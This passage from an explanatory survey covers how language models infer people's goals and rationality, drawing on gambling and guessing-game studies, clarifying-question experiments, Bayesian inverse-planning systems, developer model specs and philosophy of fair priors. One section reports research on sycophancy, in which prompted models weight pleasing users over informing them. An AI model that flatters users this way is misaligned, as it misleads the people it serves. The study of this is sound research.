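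The items were either sweets or electric shocks, which affects what a Bayesian interpreter should infer from a choice. Suppose two other sweets are worth 1 each, and X is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0. With β at 1, choosing X over one of these sweets raises the probability that X is worth 2 to 0.73, and choosing X over both together raises it to 0.81. If the items are shocks, suppose the other two are worth −1 each and X is equally likely to be worth 0 or −2. Choosing X over one shock raises the probability that X is worth 0 to 0.73, but choosing it over both together raises it to only 0.64, because most people would rather have one shock than two.

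With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation with people's of 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks, compared with 0.65 and 0.51 without reasoning. For sweets, people's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the best Bayesian models, which assume a Boltzmann-rational chooser. The 2017 study may have been in the language models' training data, but Liu and colleagues argue that the pairwise format and heavy shuffling would have prevented the models from simply recalling it.

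The models were poor at predicting people's gambles but very good at matching what people infer from one another's choices. Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that people also overestimate each other's rationality. They did not ask people to predict the gambles, though, so they could not directly compare people's errors with the models'. A 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than those others really are.

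The designer with the survey about shared folders faced this choice between matching what listeners expect and matching what speakers mean. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models for the two purposes. They also suspect that examples written by people may teach a model how people behave, while ratings of the model's answers may teach it what people expect.

### Newer models

The closest follow-ups on newer models measure the models' own choices, which are only indirect evidence of what they expect from people. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between gambles. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with a perfect maximiser of expected payoff, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 stayed below 0.5.

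People's correlation with the maximiser was 0.14, compared with 0.48 in the earlier data. Ge and colleagues attributed this to their choice of gambles, which brought out people's departures from expected value. All their problems came from three basic pairs. No leading model resembled people closely, and the best match was Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.42. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main source of the difference between the two groups. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models were more rational when they reasoned before answering.

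Telling a model to think like a person doesn't seem to fix this. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. When prompted to reason as human decision makers, the models gave fewer extreme answers, but most of the underlying patterns in their responses stayed the same.

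The pattern extends beyond gambling. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies of strategic games and finds that models are generally fairer or more cooperative than people, or play closer to what game theory recommends. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) finds that models' choices fit utility maximisation and shift predictably with context. It suggests that the models may be inferring the user's beliefs and preferences and choosing on the user's behalf, so their choices may not reflect only their own tendencies.

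Many models do allow for human limits in one well-known game. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone else guesses at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone else works that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0, which is what perfectly rational players would guess.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. For 21 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. A guess of 20 wins if the average is 30, and people's most common guesses are around 22 to 33, so these models assumed about the right amount of reasoning in people. They may have memorized how people play, since the game has been a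 standard experiment for decades. Even so, a model probably doesn't have one fixed rationality parameter for people. It might expect careful calculation from a gambler and much less from someone playing a guessing game.

### When the usual inference fails

A good interpreter should also learn how far to trust a particular speaker. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models built structures from coloured blocks, following instructions from two speakers. A typical pair of instructions was to stack three green blocks and then build a yellow stack beside them. The second instruction omits the yellow stack's height, but most people would make it three blocks high as well.

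That inference was always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but right for only four of the 12 incomplete instructions from the other, Literal Lisa. Each speaker also gave eight complete instructions, and the model saw the correct structure after every attempt.

In the first experiment, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 4. All three were confident about complete instructions from either speaker. For incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's was 0.1 lower. GPT-5.1 and Gemini therefore clearly treated Lisa's omissions as risky, while still relying on what she actually said.

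The second experiment replaced the ratings with points. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. The model could ask one question per instruction, which lost it 5 points.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

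Someone who always follows the usual inference and otherwise builds perfectly earns 120 points on Pia's incomplete instructions and loses 40 on Lisa's, for a total of 80. Someone who always asks earns 60 from each speaker, for a total of 120. Someone who asks only Lisa earns 180. GPT-5.1 was close to the first strategy and Gemini to the second, but none of the models was close to the third.

A builder should be able to learn quickly which speakers to ask. Suppose the builder knows that there are these two kinds of speaker and starts with even odds on which one is talking. The usual inference then has a 0.67 chance of being right. Asking is worthwhile whenever this chance is below 0.75, so the builder should ask. If the answer matches the inference, the probability that the speaker is like Pia rises to 0.75 and the chance that the next inference is right rises to 0.83, so the builder can stop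 asking until something goes wrong.

People did adjust their questions to the speaker, but only slightly. In an earlier version of the task, 40 people, half of the sample, asked at least one question. They asked on 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody answered them. All three models later generated descriptions that distinguished the two speakers but wrongly attributed the difference to Lisa leaving out information more often. Both speakers left out the same amount.

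### Vague requests and hidden goals

In their October 2026 comparison of FISER and CEMIR, Hosseynzadeh and colleagues divided the household requests into four levels of ambiguity, with 100 episodes at each. The success rates below are for FISER. CEMIR, which uses generated descriptions and pictures, did about equally well at every level.

| What the model has to work out | Average of four models | GPT-5 |
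|---|---|---|
| Only the literal meaning | 61% | 81% |
| The goal behind the person's earlier actions | 12% | 18% |
| What the choice of words implies as well | 6% | 8% |
| What the person prefers, which the episode leaves open | 6% | 7% |

The big drop comes in the second row, where the person's earlier actions contain evidence about the goal, so the models were mostly failing to use evidence they had. If the main obstacle were a missing prior over people's preferences, the big drop should come in the last row. The models had only seven steps and one attempt, but the same limits applied in the first row, so poor planning is unlikely to explain the whole drop. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better.

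Asking the user questions might clarify a goal that the evidence leaves open, but none of the models that Sikes and Sreedharan tested in November 2026 asked any without prompting. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which each model had to write questions first, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, played the user and answered them. The table shows how often two of the models named every goal without adding a wrong one, with and without the answers added to the same final prompt.

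| Planning problem | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Directing planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Pointing satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped both models with the blocks, but Qwen did worse on the other four kinds of problem. After reading the answers to the questions, it was much more likely to add goals that the user didn't have. On average, 36% of its final answers contained at least one such goal, up from 11%. For Gemma, the figure rose from 17% to 33%.

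Part of the problem was the simulated user, which occasionally gave false information and at other times listed all its goals, leaving the questioner nothing to infer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how useful it would be to question a real person. It does show that a model can misread an answer to its question as easily as the original request.

### Letting a language model write the Bayesian model

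Some researchers use a language model to supply the assumptions and Bayes' rule to draw the conclusion. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes one such system, called LAIP. Its language model lists hypotheses about what a person wants and estimates, for each one, how likely the person would be to take each possible action. Once the person acts, the system multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the likelihood of that action.

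In their first test, a person chooses between Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants. They walk past the open Chinese restaurant towards the Japanese one, find it closed, and go back to eat Chinese food. An onlooker should conclude that the person likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, including this one, and the researchers gave them equal priors.

LAIP, using GPT-4o, gave the correct hypothesis a posterior of 48.4%. When asked for the posterior directly, with the same hypotheses and priors, GPT-4o gave it 1.2%. LAIP's figure correctly fell to 0.3% when the person turned back even though the Japanese restaurant was open. The model's judgments about each step therefore supported a different conclusion from its direct answer. This makes it hard to say what a language model assumes about people, because the answer depends on how the researcher asks.

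Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) left less to the language model in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. In their system, LIRAS, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a description and pictures of a scene and writes a small program that lists the person's possible goals and beliefs and defines what each action does. The researchers themselves set a uniform prior and assumed that the person is Boltzmann-rational.

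LIRAS was tested on scenarios involving people choosing food trucks, astronauts crossing rough terrain, and mazes with keys and gems. Its correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, compared with 0.33 to 0.81 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one maze, people and LIRAS favoured one gem as the likely goal when each key opened only one door, but thought a second gem just as likely when keys could be reused. o3 instead rated the two gems about equally when each key opened only one door, and favoured one of them when keys could be reused.

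The inference step accounted for much of the agreement with human judgments. When Gemini wrote the same program but answered the questions itself, its correlations with those judgments in the food-truck and astronaut tests fell to 0.20 or less. Ying and colleagues scored every system by how closely its answers matched people's, on the grounds that such judgments have no correct answer. A system could therefore score well by making the same mistakes as people.

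In hybrid systems, some assumptions come from the designers and others from the language model, and the division varies by system. CLIPS, the robot assistant that inferred intent from both words and actions, used a language model only to estimate how likely a person was to phrase a request in a particular way.

| Assumption | CLIPS | LAIP | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of goals | Designers | Language model | Language model |
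| Prior | Designers: uniform | Uniform in the main tests, though the language model can write it | Designers: uniform |
| How goals lead to actions | Designers: Boltzmann rule | Language model | Designers: Boltzmann rule, with beliefs and costs from the language model |

A uniform prior gives designers less control than it seems to when a language model writes the list of possible intents. Suppose a model lists four readings of "tidy the shared folder": reorganise the files, delete duplicates, delete old drafts, or delete everything from before last year. With equal priors, the three deletion readings have a combined prior of 0.75. Using the likelihoods from the original folder example, the posterior for reorganising is 0.14, compared with 0.33 when the list had one entry for deletion. The posterior fell because the model described deletion in more detail, not because anyone judged that managers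 usually want things deleted.

Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may also propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses, which the system could then entrench. In another of their tests, LAIP infers a colleague's favourite food before a surprise party. A language model that associates the colleague's surname with a particular cuisine might fill the list of hypotheses with foods from that cuisine. In a hybrid, somebody can at least read the list and correct it, which is much harder when the language model goes straight from the request to an answer.

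### Reading trade-offs from what models say

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of polite human speech to language models' answers. In this model, developed by Yoon and colleagues, a speaker weighs informing the listener, pleasing the listener and looking good. The language models read how many stars, from one to five, a speaker thought a cake deserved, then chose what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not terrible".

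The tests covered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. The fitted parameter φ describes how the speaker wants to come across, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). φ was about 0.23 higher for models that reasoned briefly before answering than for those that didn't reason, and longer reasoning made no further difference.

Instructions changed the weights in the expected direction, but more than they change people's weights. When the prompt asked for an assistant whose goal was to make someone feel good, φ dropped sharply, the weight on information fell and the weight on appearances rose. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users rather than tell them the truth. They have not yet checked whether models trained to be sycophantic also show it.

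To find out where the weights come from, the researchers trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two sets of preference data with two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Data that rewarded truthfulness and instruction-following raised the weight on information, but Qwen's weight on information stayed higher than Llama's with every dataset and method. The starting model seems to matter more than the later feedback. Their developers had already trained both models to follow instructions, so the difference may not come from the text the models were first trained on.

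The fitted weights call for some caution because they come from the three-aim politeness model, and the weight on kindness in the human data changed greatly when the researchers added the third aim. The experiment also tests how language models talk, and a model that flatters people may not interpret what they say as flattery.

A language model whose choices don't fit its instructions may have other preferences or may choose badly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* tested these explanations on models that were told what to prioritise. Estimating both preferences and decision-making predicted new choices better than assuming the instructed preferences and estimating only decision-making. This suggests that poor decision-making doesn't fully explain these departures, though the result depends on the kinds of preferences and errors that the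 researchers allowed for.

### What developers tell their models to presume

Developers also publish rules for how their models should interpret people. The October 2026 reorganisation of OpenAI's Model Spec made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the document. Within limits that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. In Bayesian terms, the model should give a person's words a lot of weight while leaving room for other evidence. The rule doesn't specify how much other evidence is needed to outweigh them.

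In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks for more inference about the intent behind a request. Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and consider the person's deeper goals and unstated standards. For example, somebody who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. Claude should also respect people's right to make their own decisions and care about their long-term wellbeing. These last two aims can conflict, as when the late-night viewer decides to ask for another episode but may regret it in the morning.

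Under the constitution, Claude should also treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public unless the context suggests otherwise. For requests that could cause harm, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm, while others are fine to grant even if most senders have bad intentions.

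This is close to the calculation for the shared folder, where an assistant weighs the probability of each goal against how bad a mistake would be. The constitution gives no figures for how many senders have each goal, so Claude has to estimate them from its training. Anthropic has therefore written the rule for using the prior but left Claude to supply most of the prior.

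## Whether a prior over people can be neutral or fair

An assistant that has to imagine everyone who might have sent a message needs a prior over those people. Giving every possible goal the same probability seems the obvious way to be neutral. Learning the prior from what similar people have wanted should be more accurate, but it can mean judging somebody by their job, age or sex.

### Equal probabilities for which goals?

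*GIST-CMTF* gives "take care of this email" as an example of an ambiguous request. Suppose someone who wants a summary would use these words with probability 0.3, and someone who wants the email deleted would use them with probability 0.5. If these are the only candidate goals and have equal priors, the posterior for deleting is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63.

A designer might instead list a short summary and a long summary as separate goals, each with a likelihood of 0.3. With three equal priors, the posterior for deleting falls to 0.5 / 1.1, or 0.45. Listing several kinds of deletion would raise the posterior, as it did with the shared folder. The prior is uniform either way, and the person and the request are the same.

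When the list includes two kinds of summary, deleting is still the most likely single goal, at 0.45 against 0.27 for each summary. An assistant that picks the most likely goal would therefore delete an email that the person probably wanted summarised in one of the two ways.

The list of goals can also determine whether the assistant asks a question. Under the simplest rule in *GIST-CMTF*, it asks if the top goal's probability or its lead over the runner-up falls below a minimum. Suppose the minimums are 0.6 for the probability and 0.2 for the lead. With the original two goals, deleting has a probability of 0.63 and a lead of 0.25, so the assistant deletes the email. If the list instead includes two kinds of summary, the figures fall to 0.45 and 0.18, so it asks.

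Grouping similar goals before dividing the probability doesn't solve the problem, because the prior then depends on which grouping the designer chooses. The paper's six readings of the request include sending, archiving and deleting. If all six are equally likely, deleting has a prior of 1/6. If the designer gives half the probability to goals that remove the email from the inbox, deleting shares that half with archiving and gets 1/4. If the designer instead gives half to goals that involve writing to someone else immediately, only sending qualifies, and deleting shares the other half with the four remaining goals and gets 1/10.

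The designer therefore has to decide which differences between goals matter. This is easy in CLIPS, where a uniform prior over four gems is fairly natural because the gems are separate objects and the puzzle fixes their number. Everyday goals don't come as a fixed set, and *GIST-CMTF* acknowledges that choosing the right vocabulary for them is itself a design challenge.

### Priors learned from other people

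A prior based on records of what people wanted depends much less on how the designer divides up the possible intents. If 60% of past users wanted an email summarised, the total is still 60% when short and long summaries are counted separately. But the designer has to decide whose records to use. If the figure is 40% among sales staff and 80% among people over fifty, then three different priors apply to a 55-year-old salesperson, each accurate for its group. Using only the records of salespeople over fifty may help, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable figure.

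People also object to some of these groupings. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. Most doctors in the United States are men, and nurses perform some minor surgery, so by Bayes' rule the man is somewhat more likely to be a doctor. But 93% of participants said the two were equally likely to be doctors.

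Participants then read that "person X" had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was. The average rating was 2.28, well below the midpoint of 4.

In another experiment, 402 people learned that one of the two was a doctor and the other a nurse. They could share up to 30 cents with person X, and gave an average of 4 cents if X had judged the man more likely to be the doctor and 10 cents if X had called the two equally likely. In a further experiment, participants gave up their own money to punish someone who favoured the man.

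Cao and colleagues then asked other people to make the judgment themselves. Each participant imagined a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and estimated each one's chance of being the doctor, both before and after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. Participants also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could calculate what each participant's posterior should have been. The table gives the average figures for whichever of the two had performed the surgery.

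| Average probability of being the doctor | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the surgery | 69% | 30% |
| Afterwards, calculated from people's own estimates | 88% | 72% |
| Afterwards, as people reported it | 86% | 78% |

Participants favoured the man, and their answers were fairly close to what Bayes' rule required. But the gap they reported, 8 percentage points, was only about half the calculated one. They may have moved their answers partway towards equal treatment, or made an ordinary error in combining the numbers.

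A final experiment gave both tasks to the same 348 people, using pilots for the probability estimates. After learning that somebody had spoken to air traffic control during a flight, participants gave a man a 90% chance of being the pilot and a woman a 68% chance. After some unrelated questions, 79% of the same participants said that a man and a woman who had both performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. They rated person X at 3.29, still below the midpoint. Even the participants who rated X most harshly had, on average, judged the man more likely than the woman to be the pilot.

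This is good evidence of a double standard across the group, but individuals may not have noticed it. Each participant learned either that the man had spoken to air traffic control or that the woman had, so they never compared the two cases. Also, up to about 40% of participants in the earlier surgery experiment thought that nurses never perform surgery, which would make "equally likely" the correct answer.

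People also didn't object to every use of a base rate, which is how common something is in a group. When Cao and colleagues asked about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to have the job, and ratings of person X were only slightly below the midpoint. The proportion of men among butchers is similar to that among doctors, so the statistics alone can't explain the difference in responses. The researchers suggest that status or stronger norms of equality in medicine may be responsible. A designer who wanted to follow public opinion about fair priors would therefore need different rules for different jobs.

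The criticism of X might itself be Bayesian. Both a sexist and a statistician could say that the man is more likely to be the doctor. If they are equally likely to say it, and participants think sexists are four times as common as statisticians, then participants should give a probability of 0.8 that X is a sexist. They would then be inferring X's intent from a prior about the kind of person who says such things.

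### When the group should no longer matter

Accuracy and fairness sometimes require the same answer. Suppose a charity prefers to invite doctors over nurses, considers nothing else, and draws from a group in which more of the doctors are men. If the charity knows only a person's sex, a man is more likely to be invited than a woman. Once it knows that he is a nurse, his sex is irrelevant. Likewise, if a person's job matters to an assistant only because it makes some goals more likely, the assistant should ignore the job once the person has made the goal clear.

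People often fail to drop the group prior. The same team tested the charity example in 2017. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated a male doctor's chance of an invitation at 6.18 and a female doctor's at 4.36, though both had the only qualification that mattered. For nurses, the ratings were 3.70 for a man and 5.58 for a woman. The gaps nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the statements about group differences and described each person as a distinct individual.

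Cao and Banaji, in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, found a similar effect in quick associations. They told 574 people about Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse. When asked directly, most participants treated the two as equally likely to be the doctor. But on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort names and words together, most of them associated Jonathan more strongly with "doctor".

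Some participants then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor. They updated their stated beliefs, but on the test they still associated Jonathan with "doctor". The average score in Jonathan's favour fell from 0.43 at the start to 0.20, compared with 0.30 for people who had learned only an irrelevant fact. When both characters were men, test results followed the facts. An association on a timed test is not a probability, so this is weaker evidence about priors than the surgery experiments, but it suggests that someone can sincerely reject a group-based prior and still be influenced by it.

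### Can an accurate belief wrong someone?

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief based on accurate group statistics can wrong the person it is about. Many of them discuss an incident at a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat-check ticket and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, and nearly all the other Black men there were staff.

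In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu argues that a racist belief can be a wrong in itself. Basu imagines Spencer, a waiter who cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average and expects the next Black diner to tip badly. Spencer insists that he bears no ill will and is only following the evidence. Basu asks what is wrong with his belief if we accept what he says.

One answer is that Spencer does nothing wrong unless he gives the diner worse service. Another is that the wrong lies in the prejudices that led to the belief or that it could strengthen, and a third is that racist beliefs are false or hostile. Basu thinks each answer explains many real cases but not Spencer's case as he describes it. People care about what others believe of them as well as how others treat them, and racism may have shaped the world that produced the statistics. However, Basu asks readers to grant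 from the start that Spencer seems to commit a wrong, so someone who thinks he wrongs nobody until he acts will find little reason in the argument to change their mind.

According to a related view, called moral encroachment, moral considerations can affect whether the evidence justifies a belief. In the usual version, a belief needs stronger evidence when a mistake would wrong somebody. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, applies this to accepting a claim, which means taking it for granted and no longer considering that it might be false. Bolinger argues that this is rational only if the evidence directly rules out the alternative, or if the remaining doubt is too small to affect what the person should do, given how bad a mistake would be. On this account, the woman could have thought it very probable that Franklin was on the staff, but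 she should not have taken it for granted.

Moss goes further and applies moral encroachment to opinions of every kind, including probabilities, in work from 2018 that *Morality Does Not Encroach* (Goodsell and Hawthorne, 2024) quotes. If this is right, even an interpreter that never takes anything for granted could have an unjustified prior. Moss published a paper called *How to Do Without Encroachment* in 2024, so Moss may no longer prefer this explanation.

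### The case for accuracy

Defenders of accuracy can criticise the woman at the club without saying that morality changes the evidence. Franklin was wearing a suit, while the staff wore uniforms. If 95% of the Black men at the club were staff, and 1% of staff and 99% of members wore suits, the probability that a Black man in a suit was on the staff would be 0.16. The woman's mistake would have been to rely on the group statistic alone and ignore the evidence of Franklin's suit.

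Enoch and Spectre's *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* makes a more general version of this point. Knowing that most people in a group have some feature doesn't by itself show that a particular member probably has it. One also needs a reason to think this person is typical, and having no evidence to the contrary is not enough. So ordinary standards of evidence already rule out many of the beliefs that seem offensive.

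This doesn't deal with every case. If 99.9% of the Black men at the club were staff, the probability that one in a suit was staff would be 0.91. For cases like this, Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that the wrong is not in the belief. They imagine Sally, a union organiser visiting a similar club where nearly everyone from her ethnic group is staff. She assumes that Jim, who belongs to the same group, works there, and introduces herself in the hope of recruiting him. Jim is a club member and an eminent scholar. Sally has made the same inference as the woman with the coat, but it is far from clear that she has wronged him. This suggests that the order to fetch a coat did most of the harm to Franklin.

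In another of their examples, a club's racist owner has always refused to admit non-white members but unexpectedly drops the policy overnight. The next day, Jerry sees Jacob, the first non-white member, and assumes he is staff. Jerry knows what the policy was yesterday and has every reason to think the owner hasn't changed, and his conclusion follows from these premises. Anyone who calls that conclusion unjustified must explain how Jerry could reason correctly from justified premises to an unjustified belief.

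Goodsell and Hawthorne's argument about probabilities bears most directly on Bayesian interpreters. A man who hears two women talking outside an office may doubt that they are managers because he knows that very few women at the company are. If it wrongs a woman to believe that she isn't a manager, it presumably also wrongs her to think it very unlikely that she is. Moral encroachment would then have to change the probabilities themselves. They suppose that it might raise the man's probability from 1% to 30%, and argue that even a much smaller change would conflict with widely accepted rules for probabilities.

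Suppose the company has 100 women and he knows that exactly one is a manager. If he gives each of them a 30% chance of being a manager, his estimates imply 30 managers, not one. He also can't justify a higher chance for only the two women outside, because he has no evidence that they differ from the other 98.

Enoch and Spectre make a similar point with an example. Somebody who has stopped drinking comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled on them. Their partner raises the probability that they are drinking again from 0.1 to 0.8, but doesn't quite believe it. This would hurt almost as much as full belief, and an account that says only that full belief needs stronger evidence can't explain why. If people instead had a moral duty to believe against the evidence, the partner would have to think something like "the evidence says you are drinking, but I am confident you aren't", which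 is close to incoherent.

High moral stakes do not always count against using group statistics. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* suggests that high stakes make beliefs based on some racial generalisations easier to justify.

Refusing to use information about groups can also hurt their members. In one of Goodsell and Hawthorne's cases, a teacher thinks Mary, an autistic pupil, is uninterested because she doesn't make eye contact. A teacher who knew that Mary was autistic, and that autistic people often avoid eye contact, would be less likely to misjudge her. Similarly, an assistant may be less likely to misinterpret a user if it has information about how speakers of the user's first language tend to phrase requests in English.

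There is a strong case for leaving accurate probabilities alone, because an interpreter that changes them for moral reasons will misread more people, including some in the group it was trying to protect. But accuracy doesn't determine how much effort an interpreter owes someone before relying on a guess about them. Enoch and Spectre accept that people may have duties to look for more evidence or to hear someone out. An assistant could meet such a duty by asking the user what they meant.

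### Putting a price on mistakes

The right choice depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the probability. In the club example, a Black man in a suit has a 0.91 chance of being on the staff. If insulting a guest is 20 times as bad as having to look for another attendant, the expected loss is 0.09 × 20, or 1.8, for asking him for the coat and 0.91 for looking elsewhere. The woman should look elsewhere unless the probability that he is on the staff is above 20/21, or about 0.95. This calculation counts the moral consideration in how bad a mistake is and leaves the probability unchanged. Goodsell and Hawthorne likewise say that racism raises the stakes of acting on a belief, and add that the woman should have been polite even if she had been certain.

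The same calculation applies to the email. In the table, the posterior for deleting stays at 0.63 and only the losses, which are invented, change. The table is based on the assumption that the person's answer to a question would settle what they want.

| Cost of wrongly deleting | Cost of wrongly summarising | Cost of asking | Expected loss from deleting | Expected loss from summarising | Best choice |
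|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.63 | Delete |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.63 | Ask |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 0.63 | Summarise |

The first row might suit an email the person can easily recover from the bin. In the second, the email can't be recovered. In the third, the person finds questions as annoying as an unwanted summary. All three assistants infer the same thing about what the person probably wants, but each acts differently.

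How much weight to give each kind of error is also a judgment, and experiments can only show what each choice would lead to. In tests on 120 tasks with seven language models, an assistant that always acted on its top guess completed the wrong goal in 19.4% of runs. *GIST-CMTF* reduced that to 2.5%, but it asked an unnecessary question in 16.8% of the runs where the request was already clear. The paper recommends asking more readily before sending, sharing or deleting something than before reading it. It doesn't specify how many needless questions are worth asking to prevent one wrongly deleted email, and the test results couldn't settle that.

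A sum of expected losses also doesn't show who suffers them. Suppose 100 colleagues each make ten requests, 90 of them always want a summary, and the other ten always want the email deleted. An assistant that always summarises is right 90% of the time, but the same ten people suffer all 100 mistakes. If the mistakes were spread randomly across colleagues, each would suffer one on average. Bolinger makes a related argument about racial generalisations, which repeatedly expose members of a group to the same kind of mistake, so that the wrongs add up. An assistant with a good enough model of how people choose their words could learn what each colleague wants and correct the prior, but only if it remembers what it learned between conversations.

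Lawmakers and courts sometimes decide that a statistic is unfair to use even if it is accurate. Cao and Banaji note that the European Union has banned insurance premiums based on gender, and that American courts have rejected the use of base rates to determine guilt. Such rules restrict what an insurer or a court may do with a difference between groups, without requiring anyone to believe that the groups are the same.

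A designer could let each principal decide how bad each kind of mistake is, since people know best how much they mind being interrupted or losing an email. This works less well when the mistake harms somebody else. The woman at the club might have thought that mistaking a guest for an attendant hardly mattered, but her mistake insulted Franklin.

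## Philosophical arguments over whether assuming rationality describes people or judges them

A designer who thinks people are careless can lower the rationality parameter, but not all the way to zero, because then nothing a person said or did would be evidence of what they wanted. Several philosophers have argued that every interpreter faces the same limit, because nobody can understand people without treating them as roughly rational. Critics reply that the usual models assume far more than this, and that the additional assumptions come from ideas about how people ought to think.

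A hard case makes these views easier to compare. A manager tells an assistant that the auditors need last year's invoices on Friday. On Wednesday the manager writes "delete last year's invoices", and the assistant can see that no other copies exist. The manager may have typed the wrong year, wrongly believe the accountant has copies, or want to hide the invoices from the auditors.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

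Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meaning of his words. Lewis wants to know what makes it true that Karl believes one thing and wants another, and isn't offering a practical method.

Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem a year earlier. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, and adds a version for AI systems in which the interpreter starts from the system's computations. An assistant reading a manager's messages is in much the same position as Davidson's interpreter, because it can't inspect the manager's brain.

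*One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) describes the circle that this interpreter faces. The interpreter can't work out what a sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, or what the speaker believes without knowing what the sentence means. Suppose Karl utters the same sentence whenever it rains. It probably means "it's raining" if Karl has noticed the rain, but it could mean "it's snowing" if he always mistakes rain for snow. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter escapes the circle by assuming that Karl is mostly right about plain matters like the weather and working out his meanings from there.

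Interpreting a choice involves desires as well as beliefs. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) describes someone who wants to see into the next valley and can climb either of two mountains. The easy one may or may not have the view, and the hard one certainly does. Suppose the person values the hard climb exactly halfway between an easy climb with the view and an easy climb without it. They should then choose the easy mountain only if they think the chance of a view is better than even. An interpreter who knows how the person values the outcomes can therefore infer a belief from the choice. The inference wouldn't work if the person chose without regard to what they wanted or believed.

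Davidson thinks an interpreter could start with even less, knowing only which sentences a person would rather have true. He uses a version of decision theory in which a certainty is worth nothing, since nobody would pay to ensure that it will either snow or not snow tomorrow. For any sentence S, it follows that

P(S) × V(S) + P(not S) × V(not S) = 0

Here P is how likely the person thinks the sentence is to be true, and V is how much they want it to be true. Davidson might give the same value, 1, to "there is no nuclear war tomorrow" and "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". If he thinks peace is 99.9% likely and finding a quarter 1% likely, war is worth −999 to him and not finding a quarter about −0.01. The interpreter can use the difference between these two figures to work out how much more confident Davidson is of peace than of the quarter. But the equation holds only for someone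 whose preferences are consistent.

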